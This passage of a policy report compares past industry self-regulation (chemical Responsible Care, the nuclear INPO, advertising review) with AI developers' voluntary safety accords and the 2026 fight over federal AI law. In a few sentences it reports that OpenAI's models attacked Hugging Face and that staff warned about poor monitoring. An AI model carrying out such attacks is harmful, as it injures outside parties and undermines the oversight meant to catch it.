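4. They compared members with non-members, allowing for differences such as size and how well known the company was.

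Companies that polluted more than their peers were more likely to be members, as adverse selection predicts. Large and well-known companies, which had reputations to protect, were also more likely to be members. But King and Lenox found no sign that dirty companies were rushing to join over time or that clean ones were leaving.

Members also improved more slowly than non-members. The whole industry cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the decade, so members did get cleaner. But after 1990 the yearly rate of improvement rose by about 11 percentage points among non-members and by only about 2 among members.

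It is safer to conclude that King and Lenox found no benefit from the programme than that it did harm. When they controlled for fixed differences between companies, the gap between members and non-members was no longer statistically significant, although that test depends heavily on the few companies that joined or left during the period. Their models also explained less than 7 percent of the variation in yearly improvement relative to other companies.

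Companies choose whether to join, which makes it difficult to compare members with non-members. Members may have been companies that would have struggled to cut pollution anyway. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, dealt with this by looking at a company's other plants. If Dow Chemical is under local pressure over a plant in New Jersey, it has more reason to join Responsible Care, and joining also makes its Louisiana plant a member's plant. The pressure in New Jersey should not directly affect emissions in Louisiana, so any change there is more likely to come from the programme.

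The version published in 2013 covered 3,278 plants between 1988 and 2001 and found that membership in the programme raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9 percent on average. Pollution across all the plants was falling by about 4 percent a year, so an increase of that size would have offset roughly four years of progress. An earlier draft had found a rise of 7 to 9 percent in pollution relative to the size of the workforce, and only in some versions of the analysis. The exact figure is therefore uncertain, but neither the draft nor the published paper showed that the programme made members' plants cleaner on average.

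The same two economists found a much better result for accidents than for routine emissions. *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013) estimated that membership prevented about three accidents a year for every 100 plants, a reduction of 69 percent. A different statistical method gave a figure of only 0.66 accidents, but even that would save $180 million a year. A plausible reason for the difference between accidents and emissions is that an explosion wrecks the company's own plant and injures its own staff, whereas neighbours bear most of the harm from routine emissions, so companies had good reason to use the association's advice on accidents even without the threat of penalties.

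Responsible Care also helped the industry's reputation. *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* (Barnett and King, 2008) found that after Bhopal, an accident at one chemical company did more harm to the others than before, but that this harm lessened once the programme existed. An industry can evidently regain some trust through a programme that has no measurable effect on its pollution.

### What outside certification changed

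The Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002) quoted the industry's defence of Responsible Care, which pointed out that a modern management system had replaced the old codes and that a new security programme included outside verification. From 2005 every member had to be certified by an outside auditor. King himself became more optimistic, and Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* credits his research with helping Responsible Care to "achieve its promise".

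Later studies do not support this. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) compared 821 plants before and after the change and found no discernible effect of certification on emissions. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) found no significant effect on accidents at 1,136 facilities. Certification may have had benefits too small for these studies to detect.

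The chemical industry's outside audits probably disappointed in large part because they didn't check the environmental performance that the public cared about. Auditors certify that a company has a system for setting environmental goals and working toward them, but a company can have an excellent system and still set modest goals.

### The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations

The partial meltdown of a reactor at Three Mile Island, Pennsylvania, in March 1979 prompted the American nuclear power industry to regulate itself, as Bhopal later did for the chemical industry. The nuclear industry founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) that December. INPO's first chairman, quoted by Barnett and King, explained that each company with a reactor licence had become "a hostage of each other licensee".

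*Changing Business as Usual* (National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling, 2011) studied INPO as a possible model for oil companies. At the time, 26 utilities ran 104 reactors at 66 sites, and INPO inspected each site every two years. A team of about 20 people spent two weeks at the plant and several more weeks on preparation and review. A third of the team were permanent inspectors, a third were on loan from the industry for up to two years, and the rest were staff of other utilities who came for that one inspection. INPO matched the industry's salaries, so it could hire people who knew as much as those they inspected.

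INPO then graded the site from 1, the best, to 5. It kept the grades from the public, but used them to put pressure on companies in several ways:

- Once a year INPO's president gathered the 26 chief executives in a private room and revealed every site's grade. An executive whose plant had received a 4 had to explain it on the spot.
- INPO congratulated the owners of the top plants at a dinner afterwards. One former nuclear executive compared a 1 to an Academy Award.
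- The industry's mutual insurer could look at the grades and charged less for well-run plants. A company that left INPO would probably have lost its cover.
- INPO notified the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator, of serious problems at particular plants. The NRC did its own inspections and could shut a reactor down.

Joseph Rees, who wrote a book about the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), concluded that it had greatly reduced the risk of accidents. King and Lenox note that he called the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". His conclusion is plausible but hard to test. All the nuclear utilities joined INPO, so there are no non-members to compare them with, and nobody can fully separate INPO's contribution from the NRC's.

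### Peach Bottom

The best-known test of INPO's influence came at the Peach Bottom nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, which Philadelphia Electric operated. INPO's president, Zack Pate, described the case in a long letter to the company's board. Austin, a senior executive at the company, forwarded the letter to the NRC (Austin, 1988).

INPO warned the company's leaders in December 1984 that performance was declining. A year later it gave the plant its lowest grade, a 5, and Pate wrote to the chief executive that standards were "unacceptably low". Management was defensive. INPO sent another team and Pate travelled to Philadelphia to meet the top executives in private, but by autumn 1986 the grade had improved only to 4.

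The company had meanwhile hired six engineers from General Electric to make the control room more professional. The operators resented them. The engineers told management about the operators' conduct, and when that achieved nothing, they told the NRC. On March 31, 1987, the NRC ordered the plant to shut down because operators had been sleeping on duty. According to later interviews, everyone in the control room was asleep on one occasion, and operators also played video games and had rubber band fights.

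INPO had found the problem more than two years before the shutdown but could not fix it. By 2011, according to the oil spill commission, a grade of 5 triggered a shutdown, but Peach Bottom had run for more than a year after receiving one. The NRC was slow too. It criticised the plant's management in June 1986, and its chairman met the chief executive privately that November, but it acted only when control room workers came forward.

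INPO had more success once the plant was closed, because the company needed the NRC's permission to restart it. Management at first blamed the operators. In September 1987 the NRC's chairman gave the executives what a spokesman called the "strongest tongue-lashing" he had heard from the chairman, according to the Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1987). Pate wrote that the company's chief operating officer still said the reaction was about what he had expected.

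In January 1988 Pate wrote to Philadelphia Electric's board that the trouble came from the top of the company and that a reorganisation which kept the same managers would not solve it. He asked for his letter to go to every director, the plant's co-owners, the insurer and the heads of the NRC. The oil spill commission credits INPO with helping to bring about the dismissal of the company's leadership that year. The NRC also gave the company the largest fine ever for a utility (NRC, 1988).

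Private pressure on the executives failed for more than two years. It worked after the regulator closed the plant and Pate took his case to people with power over those executives.

### Advertising

American advertisers have regulated themselves since 1971 through the National Advertising Division, which the nonprofit BBB National Programs now runs. Its procedure is simple:

1. A company, usually a competitor, challenges an advertisement and pays a fee. The division can also open a case itself.
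2. The advertiser has to produce evidence for its claim.
3. The division's lawyers judge the evidence. If it is too weak, they recommend that the company change or drop the claim, and they publish the outcome.
4. The advertiser can appeal to a separate review board.
5. If the company refuses to take part or to comply, the division can refer the case to the FTC, which can sue over deceptive advertising.

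The division cannot fine anyone, and the FTC does not have to act on a referral. Companies still comply in more than 90 percent of cases, by the programme's own count. A company that refuses draws a federal agency's attention to a claim that specialists have already found to be flawed, so rewriting the advertisement is usually cheaper.

The compliance rate shows that companies obey most decisions, but it doesn't measure how honest advertising is overall. Well-known brands have more reason to cooperate than swindlers do, and changing a slogan is a fairly small sacrifice. Economists have no data on advertising comparable to the chemical industry's emissions data.

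Advertising self-regulation also benefits from rivalry, because competitors know the product, lose sales to false claims and will pay to challenge them. But Pitofsky warned in *Self-Regulation and Antitrust*, a speech he gave as chairman of the FTC, that self-regulation can let companies damage competitors "they fear they cannot defeat in the marketplace". He recommended clear and fair procedures to protect against this.

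### The conditions that separate the cases

| Condition | Responsible Care in the 1990s | INPO | Advertising | AI developers in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside checking | None required | INPO's inspectors, staff of other utilities and the NRC | Competitors complain and the division's lawyers judge | Evaluators at two companies; auditors due at six |
| Penalty | Expulsion, never used | Embarrassment, higher premiums, possible loss of insurance | Bad publicity and referral to the FTC | Mostly bad publicity |
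| Regulator in reserve | For pollution law, but not for the industry's code | The NRC can close a plant | The FTC can sue | No federal regulator for frontier models |
| Shared fate if one company fails | Strong | Very strong | Weak | Partial |

A shared fate seems to matter less to the success of self-regulation than these accounts suggest. The chemical companies had one, but their programme still failed to reduce pollution, while advertising self-regulation functions without much of one. A shared fate gives companies a reason to set up a body, but the cheapest way to protect their common reputation may be to improve the industry's image rather than its conduct.

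Regulators can act on what the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations and the National Advertising Division find, but the Chemical Manufacturers Association had no such backing for its Responsible Care program. The Environmental Protection Agency enforced pollution laws, but a company could ignore Responsible Care without breaking them. King and Lenox suggested that self-regulation may need penalties from "informed outsiders", who know enough to judge a company and gain nothing by letting it off.

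The oil spill commission gives two examples of what can happen without a strong regulator. In 2004 the Securities and Exchange Commission started a voluntary programme that left large investment banks to assess their own risks. The agency's chairman ended it in 2008, calling it "fundamentally flawed", after banks such as Bear Stearns had badly misjudged the housing market. Electric utilities had a voluntary plan for managing toxic coal ash. In 2008 a dam in Tennessee gave way and released more than a billion gallons of it. The commission concluded that self-policing is a valuable supplement to government oversight but cannot replace it.

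### How AI developers compare

AI developers have made the most progress on outside checking. But the White House accord's auditors will judge only whether a company's controls work as intended, much as auditors do under the chemical industry's Responsible Care program. Studies of that program suggest that such audits may change very little unless someone also sets a minimum standard for the controls.

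The other conditions are weaker. None of the bodies that AI developers have set up affects the companies' insurance premiums, and the Frontier Model Forum has no procedure for expelling a member. The government can intervene abruptly, as it did on June 12, 2026, when it took export control action over the cybersecurity implications of Anthropic's latest models, according to BBB National Programs' *Voluntary Review Is Not the Same Thing as AI Accountability* (2026). But occasional intervention is a poor substitute for a regulator with inspectors and published rules. The engineers at Peach Bottom could call the NRC when management ignored them, whereas the two OpenAI employees who warned executives about poor monitoring had no equivalent federal regulator for AI.

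BBB National Programs, which runs self-regulatory programmes and presumably wants more of them, argues that accountability requires standards, transparency and independent evaluation, and that merely letting the government review a company's models does not provide it. It also notes that the FTC has already acted against companies such as DoNotPay and Air AI over unsupported claims about their AI products. The advertising model could therefore work for AI fairly soon where a company makes a public claim that rivals can test, such as a claim about how well a chatbot resists jailbreaks. It would be much less useful for what happens inside a laboratory, which competitors cannot see.

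An accident at one AI developer does affect the others to some extent. OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face, and within weeks six companies were signing promises about hacking. But a customer who loses confidence in one chatbot can switch to another in minutes, so a developer may also gain business from a rival's accident. Nuclear utilities mostly sold electricity in their own territories and did not compete for customers. They also needed the government's permission to operate, as did the oil industry, according to World Nuclear News' *Nuclear power a leader in safety*. American AI developers generally do not need permission to release a model.

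In one respect AI is better placed than the oil industry was, because so few companies build frontier models that their chief executives could easily meet in private, as nuclear executives do at INPO. These companies could also afford a serious inspectorate. INPO had about 400 employees and a $99 million budget in 2010, more than 30 times the Frontier Model Forum's 2025 revenue. AI inspectors would have to work faster than INPO's, though, because a developer can release several models in the two years between INPO's visits.

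INPO's secrecy would be the most dangerous feature for AI developers to copy. Confidential grades probably make plant staff more candid, and chief executives may accept criticism from their peers more easily when it isn't made public. But people who lived near Peach Bottom did not know that the industry's own inspectors had given the plant their worst grade. That secrecy is tolerable, if at all, because the NRC inspects every plant itself and can act on what it finds. If AI developers adopted confidential grading without such a regulator, their executives would learn which laboratory had received the worst grade, and everyone else would have to trust them to act on it.

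## Whether voluntary bodies prevent binding law or prepare it

The nuclear industry's inspectors worked alongside a federal regulator that could shut a plant. AI developers are creating their voluntary bodies while Congress is still debating whether to have such a regulator, so these bodies may influence whether a law passes. Critics have accused technology companies since at least 2018 of using ethics to avoid legislation. Defenders reply that voluntary work helps people learn what a sensible law would contain. There are examples of voluntary work preventing laws and of it preparing them, and an economic model from 2000 helps explain when to expect each.

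### The charge of ethics washing

Wagner (2018), in *Ethics as an escape from regulation*, argued that governments and companies had both come to treat ethics as an easy alternative to regulation. Everyone agreed that something had to be done about technology, and starting an ethics initiative counted as taking action. He describes a conference panel at which a member of Google DeepMind's ethics team repeatedly stressed how ethical the company was. DeepMind had received the health data of 1.6 million people without a legal basis, and she blamed the British government for that.

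Wagner also criticized the European Commission, which planned to base ethics guidelines for AI on the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights. The rights in the Charter are already law, so he asked why the Commission did not simply enforce them. The Commission had threatened stricter rules if the guidelines failed, but had not said what would count as failure. He concluded that companies would probably have to violate the guidelines often and publicly before binding rules followed.

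He did not want to abandon ethics, and proposed six minimum conditions for taking an initiative seriously:

1. The people it affects take part early and regularly.
2. Someone independent oversees it.
3. It explains how and why it reaches its decisions.
4. It has a stable list of standards and can justify choosing those.
5. It does not replace fundamental rights or human rights.
6. It states how its commitments relate to existing law, and what happens if the two conflict.

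The White House accord may satisfy the condition on oversight if the auditors turn out to be independent. It does badly on explanation because the companies have not promised to publish anything about their decisions. Its only suggestion about the law is that codifying its steps may make sense at some point, the same kind of vague threat that Wagner complained about.

The philosopher Thomas Metzinger was a member of the expert group that wrote the European guidelines. In slides for a meeting at the European Parliament, Metzinger (2019) defined ethics washing as organising ethical debates in order to delay, avoid or replace regulation. Because this definition depends on motive, it would exclude a company with a sincere but useless ethics board, but might include one that improved its conduct in order to prevent a law.

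In *No red lines*, Klöver and Fanta describe how the group worked. Of its 52 members, 23 came from companies and three from industry lobby groups, while only four were experts in ethics. Metzinger and Urs Bergmann, who developed algorithms for the online retailer Zalando, had the job of drafting "red lines", or uses of AI that Europe should rule out. They held workshops and came up with several, including researching autonomous weapons, scoring citizens and automatically identifying people by their faces. Industry members then pushed to delete the term, and the final text refers to tensions that developers should weigh.

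The group was also supposed to recommend laws, but in November 2018 it suspended that discussion because it feared it would not finish the guidelines in time. This is probably the best evidence that the ethics work caused delay, since the same people would otherwise have spent that time on legislation.

Some facts fit the charge less well. A section on long-term risks was removed after two academics, Virginia Dignum and Luciano Floridi, threatened to withdraw over it, so industry was not behind every deletion. Metzinger thought the guidelines were the best in the world on the subject, although he was not proud of them, according to extracts from his op-ed that the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre published as *"Ethics washing" made in Europe*. And if companies hoped that the guidelines would prevent a law, they were disappointed in 2024, when the EU adopted its AI Act, which bans social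 scoring and restricts police use of live face recognition.

### Corporate money and the Partnership on AI

Rodrigo Ochigame made a broader accusation in *The Invention of "Ethical AI"* (The Intercept, 2019). He had spent 14 months as a graduate researcher in the AI ethics group of Joichi Ito, then director of the MIT Media Lab. Ito helped run a $27 million fund for AI ethics research. Most of the money came from two technology investors, one of whom sat on Microsoft's board, and the fund's first director had led Google's public policy on AI.

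Ochigame distinguishes three ways a government can treat a technology: leave it to voluntary principles, require technical adjustments that do little harm to profits, or restrict or even ban it. He argues that companies accept either of the first two, and that talk of "ethical AI" helps them keep restrictions off the agenda. His example is face recognition, which San Francisco and three other cities banned in 2019, while Microsoft lobbied in Washington state for a law that would require measures such as tests for bias.

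Ochigame also describes how the Partnership on AI worked on a statement to a California judicial body in late 2018 about software that estimates the risk of releasing a defendant before trial. He and his colleagues opposed the software altogether, and thought the draft legitimised it by treating bias as a technical flaw that better data could fix. After they objected, the Partnership added that many experts thought nobody should be detained on a score alone without an individual hearing. Ochigame thought this concession was easy to make, since none of the Partnership's major companies sold such software. Ito privately complained that the Partnership would "water down stuff we try to say".

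Ochigame quotes internal emails, which makes his account of the Partnership fairly convincing. It is harder to believe that a few companies created a whole academic field to avoid regulation. Researchers had reasons of their own to study biased algorithms, and he concedes that some of their work is useful. Ito and Mustafa Suleyman, who had co-chaired the Partnership, told his group that they had meant the promotion of AI ethics to be more than whitewashing, but that it had turned into that. If so, a body can end up serving its funders without anyone planning it.

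### What the charge leaves out

Bietti (2020), in *From Ethics Washing to Ethics Bashing*, agreed that ethics washing was on the rise, but thought that many critics had started to dismiss ethics itself. In Bietti's view, they had let companies define "ethics" as a board or a set of principles on a website. Bietti treats ethics as a way of reasoning about what people should do, so calling an ethics board inadequate is also an ethical argument. Ethics in this sense does not favour self-regulation over law.

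Her distinction helps with a case like Axon's. The board members who resigned over armed drones had thought carefully about when the police should be allowed to use force remotely. Their reasoning would have been just as useful to a legislator, but Axon could ignore it.

de Laat (2021), in *Companies Committed to Responsible AI*, checked the charge against what companies had done. He identified 24 companies that built their own AI and had either published principles for it or joined the Partnership on AI, then searched the web for evidence that they had acted on those principles. About three of the largest had taken valuable steps, especially by developing software tools and releasing them for anyone to use. He concluded that mere ethics washing was the wrong description of those three, which is not a wonderful result for the other 21.

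De Laat also found that about ten of the companies had publicly called for government regulation in addition to self-regulation. Most of them wanted it to focus on high-risk uses, as a middle course between leaving companies alone and banning technologies. Companies therefore do not always oppose law, but Ochigame would predict this position too, because he thinks large companies can tolerate moderate regulation. Public statements are also easy to make, and they do not show what a company's lobbyists say about a particular bill.

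### Pre-emption in numbers

A voluntary programme can prevent a law even if everyone involved is honest. *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 2000) presents a model of this regulatory pre-emption. Winning a law is expensive because its supporters have to organise and lobby, sometimes for years. An industry can therefore improve its conduct just enough that the further changes they want are no longer worth a campaign.

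Suppose, for example, that a law would be worth 80 to its backers and cost the industry 100, and that the backers are sure to get it passed if they spend 30 on a campaign.

1. By campaigning, the backers end up with 80 minus 30, which is 50.
2. A voluntary programme worth 50 to them leaves them equally well off without the effort, so they call off the campaign.
3. If the industry's costs are proportional to the benefits, the programme costs it 50/80 of 100, or 62.5. The industry saves 37.5 compared with the law.

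Thomas Lyon argued in Regulation's *Green Firms Bearing Gifts* (2003) that a voluntary programme that pre-empts a law is unlikely to harm the public, because activists who find it inadequate can use the resources they saved by not campaigning to demand a law again. However, people who would have benefited from the law without contributing to the campaign lose out, because the programme gives them less than the law would have.

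The result changes a lot if one of the assumptions does.

| Invented case | Backers' gain from campaigning | What the programme really gives them | Cost to industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| A campaign costs 30 | 50 | 50 | 62.5 |
| A campaign costs 70 | 10 | 10 | 12.5 |
| A campaign costs 30, but the backers cannot check the programme | 50 | 10, although it looks like 50 | 12.5 |

If campaigning costs 70, the backers can gain only 10 from it, and a programme worth 10 is enough to stop them. The law is worth as much as before, but the industry offers a fifth as much because the threat is weaker. If campaigning cost more than 80, the industry would not need to offer anything. A poor chance of success also weakens the threat, so what AI companies volunteer should depend partly on how likely it seems that Congress will act.

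When the backers cannot check what the industry does, even a strong threat can achieve little. They accept a programme that looks worth 50 but is worth only 10, which leaves them 40 worse off than if they had campaigned. The industry gives up 12.5 instead of the 62.5 that an honest programme would have required. Lyon's reassurance fails here because people who do not know that a programme is inadequate have no reason to resume their campaign.

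There is some evidence that the threat of regulation leads companies to act voluntarily. Maxwell and colleagues used growing membership of conservation groups as a sign that regulation was becoming more likely, and found that this growth led companies to release fewer toxic chemicals. Voluntary action meant to pre-empt regulation can therefore do real good for as long as it continues.

The chemical industry's Responsible Care programme seems closer to the case without verification. The companies graded themselves, and later studies found no sign that membership made their plants cleaner. Lyon uses the programme as his main example of pre-emption, and quotes a former president of the trade association who called it "the industry's franchise to operate". But it did not pre-empt every law, since Congress considerably strengthened the Clean Air Act in 1990, while the programme was still new.

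Verification is weak for AI too. Under the accord, auditors report their findings to the companies' own directors, so people who might campaign for a law will mostly have to guess how well the accord works.

### When voluntary action leads to law

Lyon's article in Regulation also describes a company whose voluntary action made the law stricter. In the 1980s DuPont was the world's largest producer of CFCs, the refrigerants that damage the ozone layer. Its patents had expired, profit margins were low, and it was well ahead of its competitors in developing substitutes. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 required a 50 percent cut in CFC production by 1999. After new evidence of damage appeared in March 1988, DuPont offered to stop making CFCs by 1999. By June 1990 governments had agreed to phase them out by 2000.

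When DuPont, the biggest producer of CFCs, promised to give them up, regulators could infer what they could not learn from lobbying, that the cost of doing so was probably tolerable for other producers. DuPont also stood to gain more than anyone from the stricter rule, because its competitors would have to switch to products in which it had a lead.

Voluntary inspection could prepare the way for binding AI law. If Anthropic can give six METR employees desks and broad internal access without losing its secrets, other developers will find it harder to tell Congress that close outside inspection is impossible. A company that already pays for evaluators also has a reason to want its rivals to pay for them. For the same reason, large developers could push for requirements that only they can afford, as Aidan Gomez of Cohere fears.

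Voluntary bodies can also prepare for a law by training people to test frontier models. Without them, a new agency would have to learn this work while already responsible for the models. Voluntary arrangements also let mistakes happen while they are still easy to correct. OpenAI and Anthropic have given evaluators different rights to speak to staff and publish findings, and by mid-2027 it may be clear which terms work better, whereas a statute that set one version in 2026 could have set the wrong one.

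Voluntary measures are usually faster than legislation, and they produce text that a legislature can adopt, as California did with AI companies' promise to publish safety frameworks.

These benefits depend heavily on publication. If a company learns that a test is useless and keeps the finding to itself, legislators cannot use it to write a better rule. The Frontier Model Forum's published guidance is useful preparation for a law, but a future regulator will learn almost nothing from what the Forum's members share confidentially.

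### Voluntary programmes that governments sponsor

A government helped to arrange the White House accord, but not Responsible Care. Industries usually regulate themselves when they face a strong threat of law. Lyon observes that American governments, by contrast, tend to sponsor voluntary programmes when there is little threat of law, because political opposition has ruled out anything stronger. *Self-Regulation, Taxation and Public Voluntary Environmental Agreements* (Lyon, 2000) treats such agreements as potentially weak tools for the same reason.

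His example is climate policy under President Clinton. In early 1993 the administration proposed taxes on energy, including one based on the energy content of fuels. Opposition was so strong that the administration gave up by June. Its climate plan later that year relied instead on subsidies and voluntary programmes, which replaced the tax but had not caused its defeat.

Lyon adds that voluntary programmes can still make the next law less likely. If companies expect a favourable programme after a bill fails, they have more reason to spend money on defeating it. They also have less reason to regulate themselves in the meantime, since the government may soon reward them for doing so. The accord offers companies no subsidy, but a signing ceremony with the president gives them very good publicity.

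### The Senate bill blocked on the day of the accord

On September 29, 2026, while technology executives were having lunch with President Trump, Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, asked the Senate to pass an AI safety bill by unanimous consent. This procedure skips the usual stages, but a single objection defeats it. Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Commerce Committee, objected. Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026) describes what the bill would have done:

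- An AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department would have set enforceable technical standards and security controls.
- Developers of frontier models would have had to give the board access to a new model at least 45 days before release.
- They would also have needed safety plans, which several of them had been writing voluntarily since the Seoul summit.
- They would have had 30 days to report a safety or security incident, or 72 hours if it posed an imminent threat to national security.

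Cruz gave reasons other than the accord for objecting to the bill, although the timing could suggest that the accord stopped it. He said the bill would give too much power to the board and the Commerce Department, and that he would prefer a role for "independent judges". He also wanted federal standards to address the patchwork of state AI laws, warned against legislating hastily and described AI as a race with China. He said he was still working on his own bill on catastrophic risks with the Republican leader, John Thune, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat.

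Those talks were already in trouble. *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported on September 10 that senators might introduce a bill the following week. A day later, *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* (Gold, 2026) described a split over how far the bill should go. By September 16, *Congress' AI safety window is closing* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that the chance to pass anything before the midterm elections was essentially gone. Early on September 29, hours before the ceremony, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that the talks were at a standstill. Cruz told the reporters that he was frustrated and that the committee could not take up the bill until after the election.

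Stricter proposals had stalled for much longer. A bill by the Republican senator Josh Hawley would set up a mandatory federal review of the most powerful models, with fines of at least $1 million a day for companies that refused. It went to committee in September 2025, according to LegisLetter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), a year before the accord. In July 2026 Warner introduced a bill, separate from the one Cruz later blocked, that would have required developers to give their models to the National Security Agency 21 days before release, according to PolicyRisk's *Secure A.I. Development Act of 2026* (2026).

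The accord cannot have caused problems that existed before anyone signed it, but earlier voluntary measures that year could have contributed to them. In June, Trump signed an order setting up voluntary federal reviews of new frontier models. Days later, House members published a 269-page draft bill, Mollenkamp reported for CQ-Roll Call. In August, the White House and the developers agreed on another voluntary framework. Senators who knew that the administration preferred voluntary measures may have put less effort into reaching a compromise well before September 29.

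The best evidence that the accord took pressure off Congress is House Speaker Mike Johnson's response when reporters asked about regulation that day. He did not commit to any legislation and instead talked about the industry's statement of principles and its "layers of internal and external review". His answer treated the industry's promise as a substitute for law. However, the president, a member of Johnson's party, opposed regulation, and Johnson might have found another way to avoid committing to legislation if there had been no accord.

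The accord probably made very little difference to Warner's bill, which one senator was able to defeat, but it probably made it somewhat easier for congressional leaders to wait. It did not satisfy everyone, since Hawley published an op-ed the same day calling for mandatory testing. Warner promised to keep pushing for his bill, Belmore (2026) reported in *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*.

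### Companies that ask for regulation and lobby over it

AI companies have asked for regulation more often than most industries do. In May 2023, Sam Altman suggested to a Senate committee that the government create an agency to license powerful models. In September 2026, he called for national and international standards at the UN Security Council, according to Stan. The companies behind the planned standards authority also wanted federal oversight of it until a draft executive order stalled. These requests suggest that keeping the government out was not the industry's only aim.

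AI companies have been less welcoming of regulation when lobbying on particular laws. *Time* reported in June 2023 that OpenAI had pressed European officials to weaken parts of the AI Act. The company argued that general-purpose systems such as its own should not automatically count as high-risk.

In 2024 OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed a California bill, SB 1047, months after promising in Seoul to write safety frameworks. The bill would have required developers of the most expensive models to write and follow safety plans, and it would have let the state's attorney general sue over serious harm. The companies objected to more than the safety plans, and OpenAI argued that such rules should be federal. Anthropic obtained amendments and then said that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, mainly because it singled out models by their size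 and cost rather than by how people used them.

Some of the money goes into elections. Greg Brockman, who later signed the accord for OpenAI, and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz were among the first backers of Leading the Future, a political group that started in August 2025 with more than $100 million to oppose what it saw as excessive state regulation. Brockman gave his own money, not OpenAI's. In early 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to an opposing group that supports candidates who want stronger safeguards. The companies do not form a single lobby, so anyone who says that "the industry" blocked a law should specify which part of it.

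The 2026 Senate talks show how hard it is to interpret a company's support. OpenAI was the developer most supportive of the talks, according to *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress* (Gold and Wu, 2026). The draft bill would have placed a duty of care on developers, a legal obligation to take reasonable steps to avoid harm, and allowed the government to block unsafe models. It would also have overridden state AI laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). A developer could sincerely want the duty of care, or accept it to avoid fifty sets of state rules. Both motives are plausible for a company in OpenAI's position, and both would lead to the same public statement.

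Developers' positions would be more informative if senators kept the power to block models in the bill but dropped the override of state laws. A developer that still supported the bill would have shown that it wanted federal regulation for its own sake.

### What would prove that a voluntary body stopped a law

People often claim that self-regulation has prevented a law, and rarely say what would show it. A convincing case would need most of the following:

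- **A bill that could have passed.** It should have had enough votes, or nearly enough, before the voluntary measure appeared.
- **Legislators who changed their minds.** Some supporters should have dropped the bill afterwards and given the voluntary measure as their reason, preferably in private as well as in public.
- **No better explanation.** The bill should not have had other problems that were serious enough to sink it.
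- **A comparison.** Ideally, a similar legislature faced the same events without a voluntary measure and passed the law.

Proving ethics washing in Metzinger's sense also requires evidence of motive, such as a company memo proposing an audit scheme as a way to defeat a bill. But a voluntary body can prevent a law even if no one planned it, so the absence of such a memo would not rule out that effect.

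The evidence from 2026 falls well short of showing that the accord stopped Warner's bill. Nobody counted votes on the bill, and no senator is known to have abandoned it because of the accord. The bill also faced several other obstacles, including the dispute over state laws and the president's continued opposition to regulation, which Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) had reported two weeks earlier. Europe offers a limited comparison, since the EU passed a law after its voluntary guidelines, but its politics differ from Washington's in so many ways that the guidelines can't explain much of the difference in outcomes.

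The sequence of events is also ambiguous. Under the pre-emption model, companies offer more when a law becomes more likely, and in September the threat of a bill and the companies' promises grew at about the same time. But the attack on Hugging Face and similar incidents alarmed both senators and companies, and could have produced both changes without either causing the other. Internal emails from the companies or the White House would help distinguish between these explanations, and the lawsuits now under way may make some of those emails public.

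### The argument over self-policing in 2026

Senator Brian Schatz, a Democrat from Hawaii who co-sponsored Warner's bill, argued against relying on voluntary bodies by pointing to companies' incentives. He asked whether companies heading toward "the biggest IPOs in human history" would regulate themselves when they could maximise the value of their shares. He said he was not questioning any individual executive or board, which makes the argument stronger because it would apply even if every chief executive were sincere. Each will soon answer to public shareholders and competes with companies that do too.

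Two experienced technology executives agreed with him that September. According to Stan, Bill Gates said that self-regulation was not enough for AI, and Nick Clegg criticised the idea of AI laboratories policing themselves at a conference in Amsterdam. Clegg was in charge of Meta's public affairs when its Oversight Board began work, so he knows one of the more ambitious experiments in self-regulation well.

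Trump gave the simplest defence of the voluntary approach. When a reporter asked why the public should trust technology leaders to regulate themselves, he answered, "Because they're outstanding people." Thom Tillis, a Republican senator from North Carolina, made a much better argument. He doubted that one meeting could solve the problem and saw the accord as the start of a process. The industry would work out which rules it could operate under, perhaps with a certification like the international standards for quality management, and Congress and the states could learn from that. The Cato Institute took a similarly favourable view of the accord but is less keen on the laws that might follow.

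Schatz and Tillis disagree less than it seems. Schatz argues that voluntary rules will fail when a lot of money is at stake, while Tillis was describing how to find out what the rules should be. A legislator could accept both views and use the voluntary period to learn, provided that it ends. The record on ending it is poor, since Congress has still not replaced the supposedly temporary White House commitments of 2023.

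Writing an end date into a voluntary scheme would help. The accord could have said that its provisions on auditors would become the basis of a bill by a certain month, or that a second serious incident would trigger one. Either would also have addressed Wagner's earlier complaint about vague threats. Members of Congress know the technique, since the override of state laws in the House draft from June would last only three years.

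## How voluntary promises gain legal force

Voluntary AI schemes rarely have an end date, but some of their promises have become enforceable anyway. A public promise is not normally a contract, because nobody gives the company anything in return. People who relied on the promise therefore usually need some other law to sue the company for breaking it. Apart from OpenAI's agreements with two attorneys general, four kinds of law now matter for promises about AI safety.

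| Kind of law | Who can enforce it | Against what | Maximum penalty | Use by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State laws on safety frameworks | The attorney general of California, and of New York from January 2027 | Publishing no framework, breaking it, or failing to report an incident | $1 million per violation | A watchdog has accused OpenAI of violations |
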